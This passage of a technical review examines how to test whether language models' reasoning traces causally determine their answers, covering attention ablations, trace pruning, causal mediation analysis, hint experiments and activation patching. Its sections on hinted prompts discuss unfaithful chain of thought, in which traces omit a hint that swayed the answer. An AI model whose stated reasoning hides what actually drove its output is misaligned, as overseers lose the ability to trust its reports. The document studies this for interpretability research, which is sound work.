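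Such tests are easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive way of switching off single heads with a corrected one on a copying task. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. The paper recommends a continuous measure that is not near its floor or ceiling, and matched controls on data not used to choose the heads. Bogdan and colleagues' layer-matched control meets part of this standard.

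Even if done perfectly, this test would show only that the heads matter, not that the model depended on the sentences they attended to most. Switching off a head removes everything it does, including its attention to the prompt and to unimportant sentences, and losing any of that could reduce accuracy.

### What a correlation of 0.22 permits

Bogdan and colleagues tested the sentences more directly by comparing each sentence's receiver-head score with its effect under resampling. They averaged the size of the sentence's effect on later sentences, again leaving out the nearest four. The average Spearman correlation between this effect and attention from the top 64 heads was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and the correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces. When they measured effects by attention suppression instead, the average correlation was 0.19.

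These figures concern a sentence's influence on later sentences, and that influence may not change the final answer. The relationship is also weak, with one ranking accounting for about 5% of the variation in the other. If both scores follow bell curves, the sentence with more attention will have the larger effect in about 57% of randomly chosen pairs. In a trace of 144 sentences, the 14 with the most attention would include two or three of the 14 with the largest effects, compared with one or two by chance.

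That makes attention weights slightly better than random for choosing which sentences to resample first, and perhaps useful for comparing kinds of sentence over many traces. They are far from enough to show that a particular sentence mattered, or that a sentence with little attention didn't.

The true relationship may be stronger, because resampling scores contain random error. Attention weights for a fixed trace do not, so the observed correlation is roughly

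$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

where reliability is the correlation to expect between two independent sets of resampling scores. If it were 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.31, and if it were 0.25, about 0.44. An experimenter can estimate it by splitting the rollouts in half and scoring every sentence twice.

Du and colleagues accounted for the same measurement noise when they asked language models to pick out important steps. They compared the models with a noise ceiling, the best result possible given sampling error. The models fell well short of it, so noise could not fully explain their poor performance. A similar ceiling for attention scores would show how much of the gap between 0.22 and 1 is due to noise.

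Position could push the correlation either way. If attention and measured effect have correlations of $r_{az}$ and $r_{ez}$ with position, the correlation that remains after adjusting for position is

$$r_{ae\cdot z}=\frac{r_{ae}-r_{az}r_{ez}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{az}^2)(1-r_{ez}^2)}}.$$

Suppose both measures have a correlation of 0.4 with sentence position, because late sentences have only nearby sentences after them. Controlling for position then reduces the correlation between the measures from 0.22 to 0.07. If one measure's correlation with position is 0.4 and the other's is −0.4, controlling for position increases the correlation between them to 0.45.

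JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried the comparison on legal reasoning in a five-day project described on the forum LessWrong. The models read invented criminal cases and gave a verdict of guilty or innocent. The correlation between a sentence's average attention and its effect on the verdict was 0.23. Recent sentences got high attention whether or not they mattered, and most of the important sentences got less attention than average.

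The near match with 0.22 is a coincidence at best. JeaniceK and colleagues used a different correlation (Pearson), didn't restrict the average to receiver heads, and measured effects on the verdict instead of on later sentences. Their attention analysis used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five cases and ten rollouts, which can give a standard error of 0.22 for a single difference between batches. They acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect a stronger relationship.

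They also found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31. Bogdan and colleagues had found receiver heads concentrated in the later layers of the Qwen model, but not in those of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The pattern may therefore depend on the task or the sample of traces.

### Attention from the answer

The scores so far average the attention from all later sentences, but an experimenter could instead count only the attention from the answer. JeaniceK and colleagues found no clear sign that the verdict sentence attended especially to the important sentences.

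Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) got a much more positive result in *ATTNPO* by testing each head separately. They chose 300 mathematics questions that were fairly easy for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and used three other language models to label the steps in its traces as essential or redundant. They kept only the steps all three agreed on. For each head, they measured how often an essential step got more attention per token from the worked solution than a redundant one did.

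The best head ranked 95% of these pairs correctly, and the best head in a 7-billion-parameter model ranked 96% correctly. Most heads did no better than the 50% expected by chance, and some did worse, so averaging over all heads would probably have weakened this signal.

But the labels come from other models, which judged from the text which steps were essential, and Du and colleagues found that such judgments poorly predict a step's actual effect. The worked solution also restates the essential steps, so a head that only attends to matching text would rank them highly even if the model could have produced the solution without them.

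Nie and colleagues did run a causal test on harder problems from AIME 2024. They removed the 30% of steps with either the highest or the lowest scores, then had the model write a solution. Removing high-scoring steps lowered performance, while removing low-scoring ones had little effect. This is better evidence that the scores reflect how much the answer depends on each step. But their performance measure, pass@32, counts a question as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so it can miss large drops in the success rate. If each attempt's chance of success on a question fell from 50% to 20%, pass@32 would still be above 99%.

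An experimenter can also learn how to combine heads instead of choosing among them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) records the attention from every head in every layer, 1,152 values in one example, and trains an estimator to predict the effect of removing a region of an image from the input. This could work for reasoning steps too, but researchers would first need to measure the effects of removing enough steps to train the estimator.

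### Pruning traces by attention

Such scores could help developers shorten traces, which would then cost less to generate. *FROST* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a few steps get most of the attention when a model begins its answer, and illustrates this with one GSM8K question. Its score adds up the attention to all the tokens in a step instead of averaging it, so it favours long steps.

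FROST doesn't delete low-scoring steps directly. It changes the formula for attention weights throughout the model and then fine-tunes the model on worked mathematics problems. If $x_i$ is the score that a head calculates for token i before converting scores to weights, the new weight is

$$\mathrm{Softmax}_1(x_i)=\frac{\exp(x_i)}{1+\sum_j\exp(x_j)}.$$

The extra 1 lets the weights sum to less than one, so a head can give low weight to everything. For a given set of scores, the function shrinks every weight by the same factor, although Luo and colleagues describe it as suppressing low weights while preserving high ones. With scores of −2 and −3, the ordinary weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the new ones are 0.11 and 0.04, in the same ratio. Any sharper focus on important steps must come from the fine-tuning or from the combined effect of the change over many layers.

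On four mathematics collections, FROST cut the average response of Phi-4-Reasoning from 1,414 tokens to 450 and raised average accuracy from 44.7% to 51.7%. The same fine-tuning with ordinary attention gave 42.3% and 1,596 tokens, so the new formula made a difference. But the baseline is surprisingly weak. It solved only 6.7% of AIME 2024 problems with about 1,000 tokens each, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the ThoughtFold experiments solved 55.4% with about 13,000. And since FROST alters attention everywhere, its success doesn't show that the original model made no use of its low-attention steps. Luo and colleagues say the method may sometimes prune important steps that get little attention.

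In *ThoughtFold*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) delete reasoning steps and check whether the model still answers correctly. They take a trace with a correct answer and search for the shortest opening that still leads to that answer. They score the remaining steps by the average attention each receives from the answer's tokens in the model's middle layer, then search for the smallest share of top-scoring steps that still leads to the answer. A shortened trace passes if at least three of four continuations are correct. The authors then train the model to prefer the shorter traces.

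The following results for Qwen3-8B are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 77.08% | 9,932 |
| With traces cut at the end | 78.68% | 6,628 |
| With traces cut at the end and pruned at random | 77.90% | 6,511 |
| With traces cut at the end and pruned by attention | 79.00% | 5,874 |

About four-fifths of the token savings come from cutting the end of the trace, a step that doesn't use attention. Compared with random pruning, pruning by attention raised accuracy by 1.1 points and saved a further 10% of tokens. This suggests attention scores contain some useful information, although part of such a small difference could come from variation between training runs.

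The choice of layer hardly mattered. Accuracy was 78.72% using attention from the first layer, 79.00% from the middle layer and 78.85% from the last, and the token counts were within 1% of one another. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. But no information has moved between positions before the first layer, so its attention weights can reflect only which tokens are present and where they are. Since first-layer attention kept most of the advantage over random pruning, wording and position may explain much of that advantage.

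### Controls for pruning

A pruned trace that still leads to the right answer is weak evidence that the scores identified the steps the model depended on. In the pencil problem, a score that ranked either step 3 or step 4 last would pass this test, because the other step still contains the 31. Nikankin and colleagues' random-order search suggests that long traces offer many such choices of what to remove.

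ThoughtFold rejects any pruning that fails its checks, so its success is even less informative about the attention scores. Liu and colleagues accordingly use attention only to rank candidates for deletion. Their final accuracy figures also come from a retrained model generating new traces, so they measure how well the training worked, not what the original model's answers depended on.

A better test would delete the same amount of text in several ways from the same traces and have the original model answer immediately. Random pruning shows how much any deletion would hurt. But steps near the end tend to get more attention and often contain the answer, so the test also needs a position-matched control, which instead deletes random steps of similar length from similar places in the trace.

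| Steps deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 30% with the least attention | 78% |
| Random 30% | 70% |
| Random 30%, matched for position and length | 77% |

Pruning by attention beats random pruning by eight points here, but seven of those points come from position and length. Neither the random pruning in ThoughtFold nor the comparison of high- and low-scoring steps in ATTNPO separates the effect of attention from the effects of position and length. The experimenter should also exclude questions that the model can solve without a reasoning trace and steps that merely state the answer, as Nikankin and colleagues did.

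## Separating the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the prompt

A change to the prompt can affect the answer directly, through the trace, or both. Causal mediation analysis separates these effects by pairing a prompt with a trace that the model generated for a different prompt.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let X be the prompt, R the trace and Y the answer. Suppose an experimenter changes the pencil prompt from 3 boxes to 4, which changes the right answer from 31 to 43. Let Y be 1 if the model answers 43 and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_{x,R(x')}$ be the result when the model reads prompt x followed by the trace it wrote for prompt x′. With 0 for the original prompt and 1 for the changed one, the total effect, natural direct effect and natural indirect effect are

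$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{TE}&=E[Y_{1,R(1)}]-E[Y_{0,R(0)}],\\ \mathrm{NDE}&=E[Y_{1,R(0)}]-E[Y_{0,R(0)}],\\ \mathrm{NIE}&=E[Y_{0,R(1)}]-E[Y_{0,R(0)}].\end{aligned}$$

We measure the direct effect by changing the prompt and keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect by keeping the old prompt and using the new trace. Here are invented probabilities of the answer 43.

| Prompt | With the trace for 3 boxes | With the trace for 4 boxes |
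|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 4 boxes | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The total effect is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96, the direct effect is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.01 = 0.54. The two parts add up to only 0.78. The other 0.18 appears only when the prompt and the trace change together, perhaps because the model sometimes relies less on a trace that contradicts its prompt.

Course notes from the University of Washington use a different convention, measuring the indirect effect with the changed prompt in place. That gives 0.97 − 0.25 = 0.72, and the direct and indirect effects then add up exactly to the total effect. The trace accounts for 75% of the total effect under this convention and 56% under the first. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses the older names "pure" for the first kind of indirect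 effect and "total" for the second, and notes that the pure indirect effect and the direct effect are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models.

The gap can be much larger. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives the example of a training programme that raises a pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by getting students to do more homework (the mediator). The extra homework without the programme would raise the rate by 3.5 points, so the homework is sufficient for 7% of the gain. The programme without the extra homework would raise it by 32 points, so the homework is necessary for 30% of the gain.

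*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines the mediated effect of an agent's step as the total effect minus the direct effect. The direct and mediated effects therefore always add up to the total, so a matching sum is not evidence that the estimates are correct. An earlier version of the paper reported that the sum was right to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper dropped that figure because it tested only the computer's subtraction, and instead compares its estimates with effects worked out by hand.

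### Which assumptions hold

Natural effects are hard to estimate in studies of people. Even if a researcher assigns the training programme at random, motivated students may both do more homework and score higher, which makes homework look more effective than it is. Natural effects also combine the treatment from one condition with the value the mediator would have had in the other. According to Pearl, even randomising both the treatment and the mediator cannot guarantee a valid estimate, because nobody can go back and observe how the same person would have behaved under the other condition.

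With a language model, an experimenter can rerun history. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied the method to models' internal components, points out that researchers can produce a model's output under any intervention they like. For traces, the main assumptions hold by design:

- The experimenter sets the prompt, so no outside factor influences both the prompt and the answer.
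- The experimenter also pastes in the trace, so no outside factor influences both the trace and the answer in that run.
- If the experimenter samples each answer with fresh random numbers, the luck that shaped a trace can affect the answer only through the text.

Three difficulties remain. First, a prompt usually has many possible traces, so the experimenter must average over a fair sample of them. Second, a trace about 4 boxes is off-policy after a prompt about 3 boxes, and the model may respond to the mismatch itself. Third, the mediator is only the text. The model recomputes the activations at the pasted tokens with the new prompt in context, so any information those activations carry from that prompt counts as part of the direct effect.

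### The first measurements

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply mediation analysis to chains of thought, in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They tested twelve models on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts), GSM8K and a set of questions about causes. They had GPT-4 rewrite each question and discarded bad rewrites by hand. One rewrite replaced Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", which reverses the answer.

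They then paired each of the two questions with each of the two traces and measured each effect as a drop in accuracy on the original question. ChatGPT and GPT-4 used their own traces for what the paper calls "natural" effects, and models read traces written by GPT-4 for "controlled" effects. In Pearl's usage, by contrast, a controlled direct effect holds the mediator at a value the experimenter picks. Pearl notes that there is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing a variable cannot disable the direct path.

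The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with the indirect effect first and the direct effect second.

| Model | Source of traces | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Itself | 40.0 / 22.2 | 21.0 / 30.0 | 29.1 / 48.0 |
| ChatGPT | Itself | 15.3 / 9.1 | 56.3 / 1.0 | 21.1 / 27.4 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 | 4.6 / 10.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 / 25.0 | 27.5 / 8.5 | 2.3 / 1.1 |
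| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 / 30.5 | 1.4 / 36.7 | −2.3 / 8.6 |
| Stable Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 3.5 / 2.5 | 45.1 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0.1 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably use their reasoning steps. They also suggest that training on human feedback discourages faithful reasoning, citing larger direct than indirect effects in ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows this pattern for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on GSM8K ChatGPT's indirect effect was more than three times its direct effect. Stable Vicuna, which was also trained on human feedback, had a larger indirect than direct effect on all three tasks.

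Small effects are hard to interpret because accuracy cannot fall by more than its starting value. Paul and colleagues note that small models were close to guessing on the causal questions, so their accuracy could not fall much. The same limit may partly explain why ChatGPT's indirect effect on GSM8K fell from 65.6 points for two-step problems to 21 for six-step ones. Longer problems are usually harder, so the model probably started from a lower accuracy.

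GPT-4's indirect effect on GSM8K was modest for a different reason. When given a trace for the altered problem, it often rejected the steps as wrong and wrote correct ones. The swapped trace was then only the beginning of the reasoning, so the score partly measured GPT-4's ability to repair errors.

### What borrowed traces measure

Paul and colleagues used traces from GPT-4 because small models often could not write plausible ones. Using the same source for every model also makes the models easier to compare. But the results show how a model responds to GPT-4's reasoning, and it may respond differently to its own.

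ChatGPT is the only model in the study with results for both its own traces and GPT-4's. On GSM8K, the source of the traces hardly changed the indirect effect. But the effect was much smaller with GPT-4's traces on StrategyQA (2.6 points, versus 15.3 with its own) and on the causal questions (4.6 versus 21.1). An experimenter who had only GPT-4's traces would have concluded that ChatGPT nearly ignores reasoning on these two tasks. This is only one model, but the pattern resembles Macar and colleagues' finding that off-policy text matters less in decisions than in mathematics. The smaller models' low indirect effects on StrategyQA may therefore understate how much they use their own reasoning.

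### Training a model to follow its trace

Paul and colleagues also developed FRODO, a training method that uses two small models. The first model learns to write traces by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the better one. It learns to prefer correct traces over irrelevant ones and over traces that lead to a different answer.

The second model reads the question x and a trace, then answers. Let $r_w$ be a correct trace with answer $y_w$, and $r_l$ a counterfactual trace with answer $y_l$. Training combines three losses. One rewards answering $y_w$ after $r_w$, and another rewards answering $y_l$ after $r_l$. The third uses the model's raw score h for the correct answer and penalises the model unless the correct trace raises that score by at least 1:

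$$\max\big(0,\;1-[h(x,r_w,y_w)-h(x,r_l,y_w)]\big).$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the bracket, which would reward the opposite behaviour and is presumably a slip.

On StrategyQA, swapping in a counterfactual trace changed the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter FRODO model by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for ordinary training on traces. On QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physical relationships, the figures were 31.2 and 29.2. These gains are unsurprising, because the second loss trains the model to do what the test measures. A model that follows any trace will also follow a wrong one. And since one model writes the trace and another answers, the result doesn't show that a single model relies on its own reasoning.

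*CASE* (2026), a later training method, describes the ideal model as one whose answer depends only on the trace, so that $p(Y\mid X,R)$ becomes $p(Y\mid R)$. It says this is difficult to achieve with natural-language reasoning.

### Structures that imply one answer

A free-form trace may not determine what the answer should be, so it is hard to tell whether a new answer follows from a new trace. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the model fill in a structure from which a fixed rule gives the answer. In RiceChem, the model grades a chemistry student by marking six to eight statements true or false, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the true ones. An experimenter who flips an entry therefore knows what the new grade should be.

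The other tasks work similarly. In AVeriTeC, answers to yes-or-no questions determine whether a claim is true. In TabFact, a database query determines whether a statement fits a table. In CRUXEval, a record of a program's variables determines the program's output.

Let $m_i$ be the model's own structure for question i, $y_i$ its answer and g the rule. With an asterisk for the edited structure and the answer that follows it, the two main scores are

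$$F_{\mathrm{ID}}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[g(m_i)=y_i],\qquad F_{\mathrm{Strong}}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[g(m_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ g(m_i^*)=y_i^*].$$

Somov and colleagues tested twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They treat the gap between the scores as a sign that a model only appears to use its structure. They report an average gap of around 18–23 percentage points on every task except TabFact, where it was smaller.

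That gap overstates the effect of editing. Suppose a model always uses the rubric but adds it up wrongly at random 30% of the time. It will be consistent on 70% of questions before the edit, 70% after it and 49% both times. The gap is then 21 points, although the edit didn't change how the model works. It is fairer to compare consistency before the edit with consistency after it, which Somov and colleagues also report. These are their average results across the twelve models.

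| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The edits made little difference on RiceChem, and models were more consistent after them on TabFact. Consistency dropped clearly on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, where a model can often answer without using the structure. Models judged 82% of AVeriTeC claims correctly without any structure, and a CRUXEval prompt contains the whole program. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent on 74% of CRUXEval questions before the edit and 17% after it, while the smallest was consistent on 26% both times. The large model had probably worked out the output from the code.

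Models more often followed edits that made a correct structure wrong than edits that corrected a wrong one. Somov and colleagues conclude that models are easier to disrupt than to repair. But the corrections apply only to questions on which the model had already made a mistake, so the difficulty of those questions may explain part of the difference.

To test whether the models were just bad at applying the rule, Somov and colleagues let them pass the structure to a tool that applies the rule for them. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases. They take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from faulty calculation, but for CRUXEval they argue that the tool stopped models from bypassing the trace. Both explanations predict the same result, because a model that only has to copy the structure can't miscalculate or substitute its own answer.

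Telling models to give the structure priority had mixed results. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest wording raised $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ on RiceChem to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ almost unchanged at 29%. A model can therefore become much more accurate without following its structure more closely.

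### Moving a hinted trace to a clean prompt

Macar and colleagues' experiment with a professor's hint uses the same crossed design, but transfers progressively longer parts of the trace. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered each MMLU question 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer more common by over 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one trace produced with the hint that never mentioned it, and cut it after each sentence. They placed each partial trace after the prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations.

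*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier account of the work, offers an example. If the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time from a clean prompt and 30% of the time after the first 8 of 30 hinted sentences, those sentences add 20 percentage points to the error rate.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the trace, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests that the hint made it less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls, how it phrases them and when it backtracks, rather than making the model settle on the professor's answer and then invent a justification.

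The choice of traces limits what the rising curve can show. Every trace had ended in the wrong answer, and pasting in more of a trace like that will generally make the answer more likely, whatever led the model to write it. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce a similar curve, and would be a useful control. To estimate the hint's average indirect effect, an experimenter would also have to transplant a random sample of hinted traces, including those in which the model did not follow the hint. The earlier account does link the curve to the hint, since the sentences that most increased the probability of the wrong answer also tended to be those the hint had made more likely.

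The experiment doesn't also put traces from the clean prompt into the hinted one, which would test the hint's direct effect. It therefore can't show what share of the hint's influence passes through the text.

Macar and colleagues did estimate a share for a related question, using a regression to study how a candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender affected a model's decisions about résumés. On average, the kinds of sentence in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of eight résumés. Here the experimenters did not set the mediator, the kinds of sentence, so the assumptions about confounding no longer hold by design. An unwritten impression of the candidate could influence both the sentences and the decision, and all of its influence on the decision would then be counted as an effect of the sentences.

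### Blocking the prompt or the trace

Crossed designs need a second prompt, and someone has to think of a suitable change. Jia and colleagues looked for measures that work on a single prompt and trace. They mask attention, as attention suppression does for a single step, but hide either the whole prompt or the whole trace from the answer's tokens. They then calculate

$$\begin{aligned}\text{KL-DE}&=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid X,R)\,\|\,p(Y\mid R)\big),\\ \text{KL-Nec}&=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid X,R)\,\|\,p(Y\mid X)\big).\end{aligned}$$

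A large KL-DE should indicate a direct effect of the prompt, and a large KL-Nec should mean that the answer needs the trace. But KL-DE can miss part of the direct effect, because the first mask still lets the trace's tokens attend to the prompt, and their activations may pass on information that the text does not contain.

Jia and colleagues also use gradients. For each token t, they calculate $g_t$, the sensitivity of the answer's loss (its negative log probability) to a small change in the numbers that represent the token. The prompt's share of the total is Grad-DE and the trace's share is Grad-Nec:

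$$\text{Grad-DE}=\frac{\sum_{t\in X}g_t}{\sum_t g_t},\qquad \text{Grad-Nec}=\frac{\sum_{t\in R}g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer itself, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the trace's is 0.7. When the answer's own share is small, these two shares add up to nearly 1, so each can be roughly predicted from the other and their agreement is weak confirmation. The shares also depend on length, so a trace with twice as many tokens will tend to have a larger share even if each token matters no more than before.

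To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using graduate-level science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this test, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces did, compared with 54.3% of the distilled model's. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the gradient measures and on a measure of how well a separate model could predict the answer from the trace. On KL-Nec, the distilled model scored as more faithful. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is an unreliable guide to faithfulness and use the gradient measures as their main ones.

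Their second reason to distrust masking is that, in a model that had become almost certain of its answers, KL-DE rose and fell with the small amount of uncertainty that remained, while Grad-DE varied more smoothly. Unlike the ranking, this objection doesn't depend on the hints. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still get the order right half the time.

### Whether acknowledging a hint shows necessity

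Anthropic compares the hint test to slipping a student the answer before an exam and checking whether the student admits to using it. The test measures whether the trace mentions something that influenced the answer. Jia and colleagues call this completeness, and a trace can be necessary without being complete.

Suppose the pencil prompt again contains a note with the owner's count of 33, and two models both answer 33 with probability 0.98. The first writes that it will trust the owner. When its trace is hidden, it still reads the note and answers 33 with probability 0.95. The second never mentions the note but writes 3 × 12 = 38, and when its trace is hidden, it answers 33 with probability 0.30. If all other answers are grouped into one outcome, KL-Nec is about 0.01 for the first model and 1.09 for the second. The first model is open about relying on the note, but it correctly scores far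 lower because it did not need its trace.

KL-Nec may therefore have ranked the two real models correctly. Restricting the test to questions on which the hint changed the answer makes this more plausible, since a model that openly adopts a hint can usually do so from the prompt alone. The transplanted traces are the reverse case, because they influence the answer but never mention the hint. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2025) likewise found that a trace's influence and its faithfulness do not always go together on commonsense and analytical questions. Whether a trace acknowledges the hint is a reasonable test of its completeness, but it does not show whether a measure of necessity is correct.

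An intervention gives a better yardstick, and Jia and colleagues ran one in a separate experiment on arithmetic. They changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the trace, measured how far each change shifted the answer's distribution, and calculated

$$\frac{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}|-|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}|+|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}.$$

The score is positive when the answer follows the number in the trace and negative when it follows the number in the prompt. During ordinary reinforcement learning with hints that were right 75% of the time, a small model's score became more negative, so its answers depended more and more on the prompt's copy of the hint. In an alternative training method, only the trace's tokens contributed directly to the changes in the model's weights. The score then stayed near or above zero, and the model mentioned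 the hint more often. Necessity and acknowledgement rose together in that experiment, but only the score tested whether the answer used the trace's contents.

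## Replacing a step's internal activations

Activation patching changes the model's internal activations at a step's tokens and leaves the text unchanged. Most of the interventions described so far change the text available to the model, by editing the trace, cutting it short or hiding part of it.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the trace. This is the clean run.
2. Change the prompt so that one step has a different result, and run the model again. This is the counterfactual run.
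3. At a chosen layer, record the activations at the tokens where the counterfactual run states that result.
4. Replay the clean trace to the end of the same step, replacing the activations at the matching tokens with the recorded ones.
5. Let the model continue, and check whether it gives the answer that follows from the counterfactual result.

In the pencil problem, the changed prompt could again have 4 boxes, so step 2 reads "4 × 12 = 48" and the answer is 43. The experimenter takes the activations at that 48 and inserts them at the 36 in the clean run. The clean run's text still reads "3 × 12 = 36", but the model may continue as if it had read something else.

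| What the model writes next | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "48 − 5 = 43" | 43 | It used the inserted result |
| "36 − 5 = 31" | 31 | It recomputed the product, or read the 36 at a layer the patch did not change |
| "40 − 5 = 35" | 35 | The patch disrupted the calculation |

As with text edits, getting the predicted answer is much better evidence than getting just any wrong answer. Almost any foreign activations can disrupt a calculation, but disruption alone would rarely produce exactly 43. *SCIT* (2026) places this kind of test in a line of work on "interchange interventions" that includes a 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues.

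An answer of 43 shows that the model's answer depends on the activations at the token for 48. This usually means that the model used the number 48, but not always. The activations may also hold the number of boxes, or 43 itself if the model has already done the subtraction inside its layers.

### Lookup chains with invented names

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt contains a list of facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and a question that requires following a chain of two to six of them. For example, a prompt might include "The guard of Blen is Torvik" and "The teacher of Torvik is Sarn", with a question about who teaches Blen's guard. The model writes each name in the chain on its own line and then gives the answer. The names are invented, so the model can't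 have learned them in training.

The researchers used 50 questions of each length. For every link, they made a second prompt where one fact leads to a different name. The original prompt also contains the facts needed to continue from that name, so the model can always reach the predicted answer. They kept only clean runs with the correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one.

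These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with patches to the stated steps at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patch the name in the stated step | 76.9% |
| Insert the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the name in the prompt's fact, then regenerate the whole trace | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the name in the text and let the model continue | 88.2% |

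In another control, they inserted the activations of a name from an unrelated question. The model answered with that name in 1–15% of cases, so it was not usually just repeating whatever name they inserted. Patches to the stated steps produced an answer that was neither the original nor the predicted one in at most 19% of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count a step as load-bearing if the patch produces the predicted answer. About three-quarters of the steps met this standard. The model could have followed the whole chain from the prompt without using its written steps, so this is good evidence that it usually did use them. But the last step in each chain states the answer, and these last steps made up a quarter of the 1,000 steps they prepared. A model can pass the test on those steps just by copying the answer.

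The patches worked about equally well at layers 4 and 8 (78.3% and 76.9%), but had no effect by layer 20. Attention copies information from a step to later tokens at every layer, and a patch at layer 20 is too late to change what it copied in earlier layers, which probably includes the original name. A failed patch at a late layer is therefore not evidence that the model didn't use the step.

### Does text editing overstate dependence?

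Editing the text produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did on the same steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on a step, and that its scores should be treated as upper bounds. Calculated from their percentages, the 851 matched cases split roughly as follows.

| | Text edit gave the predicted answer | Text edit did not |
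|---|---|---|
| Patch gave the predicted answer | 640 | 14 |
| Patch did not | 111 | 86 |

The difference between 111 cases and 14 is clearly not due to chance. It could mean either that text editing finds dependence where there was none or that patching misses real dependence.

Text editing could overstate how much the model relies on a written step. In the clean run, the model might get the next name directly from the prompt, but once a different name appears in its trace, it might continue from that one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that the model may simply be rereading a transcript that no longer fits. This objection is weak by itself, because a model also normally uses a written step by rereading the transcript.

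There are stronger reasons to think the patch misses some dependence. A text edit changes what later tokens can read from the name at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name readable in the layers below. The patch also replaced only part of the name when the two names had different numbers of tokens.

The control that patches the prompt gives some idea of how much this matters. The model needs the fact in the prompt to find the name, so a perfect patch there should change the answer nearly every time, but the patch changed it 83% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat 83% as the ceiling for their method and report that the stated steps reach about 96% of it, although 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%. If patches to the stated steps miss dependence as often as patches to the prompt do, the true share of steps the answer depends on would be about 93%, which is higher than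 the text-editing rate. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of patch may not fail equally often. Still, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane are inconsistent in correcting for the ceiling when they describe the steps but not when they compare patching with text editing.

The layer-4 result also suggests that the patch misses something. Activations in early layers mostly reflect which token is present, so patching them resembles swapping the word, as the paper acknowledges. But the layer-4 patch still fell about ten points short of an actual word swap, most likely because it left the lowest layers unchanged. Patching several layers together in the 111 disputed cases would test this.

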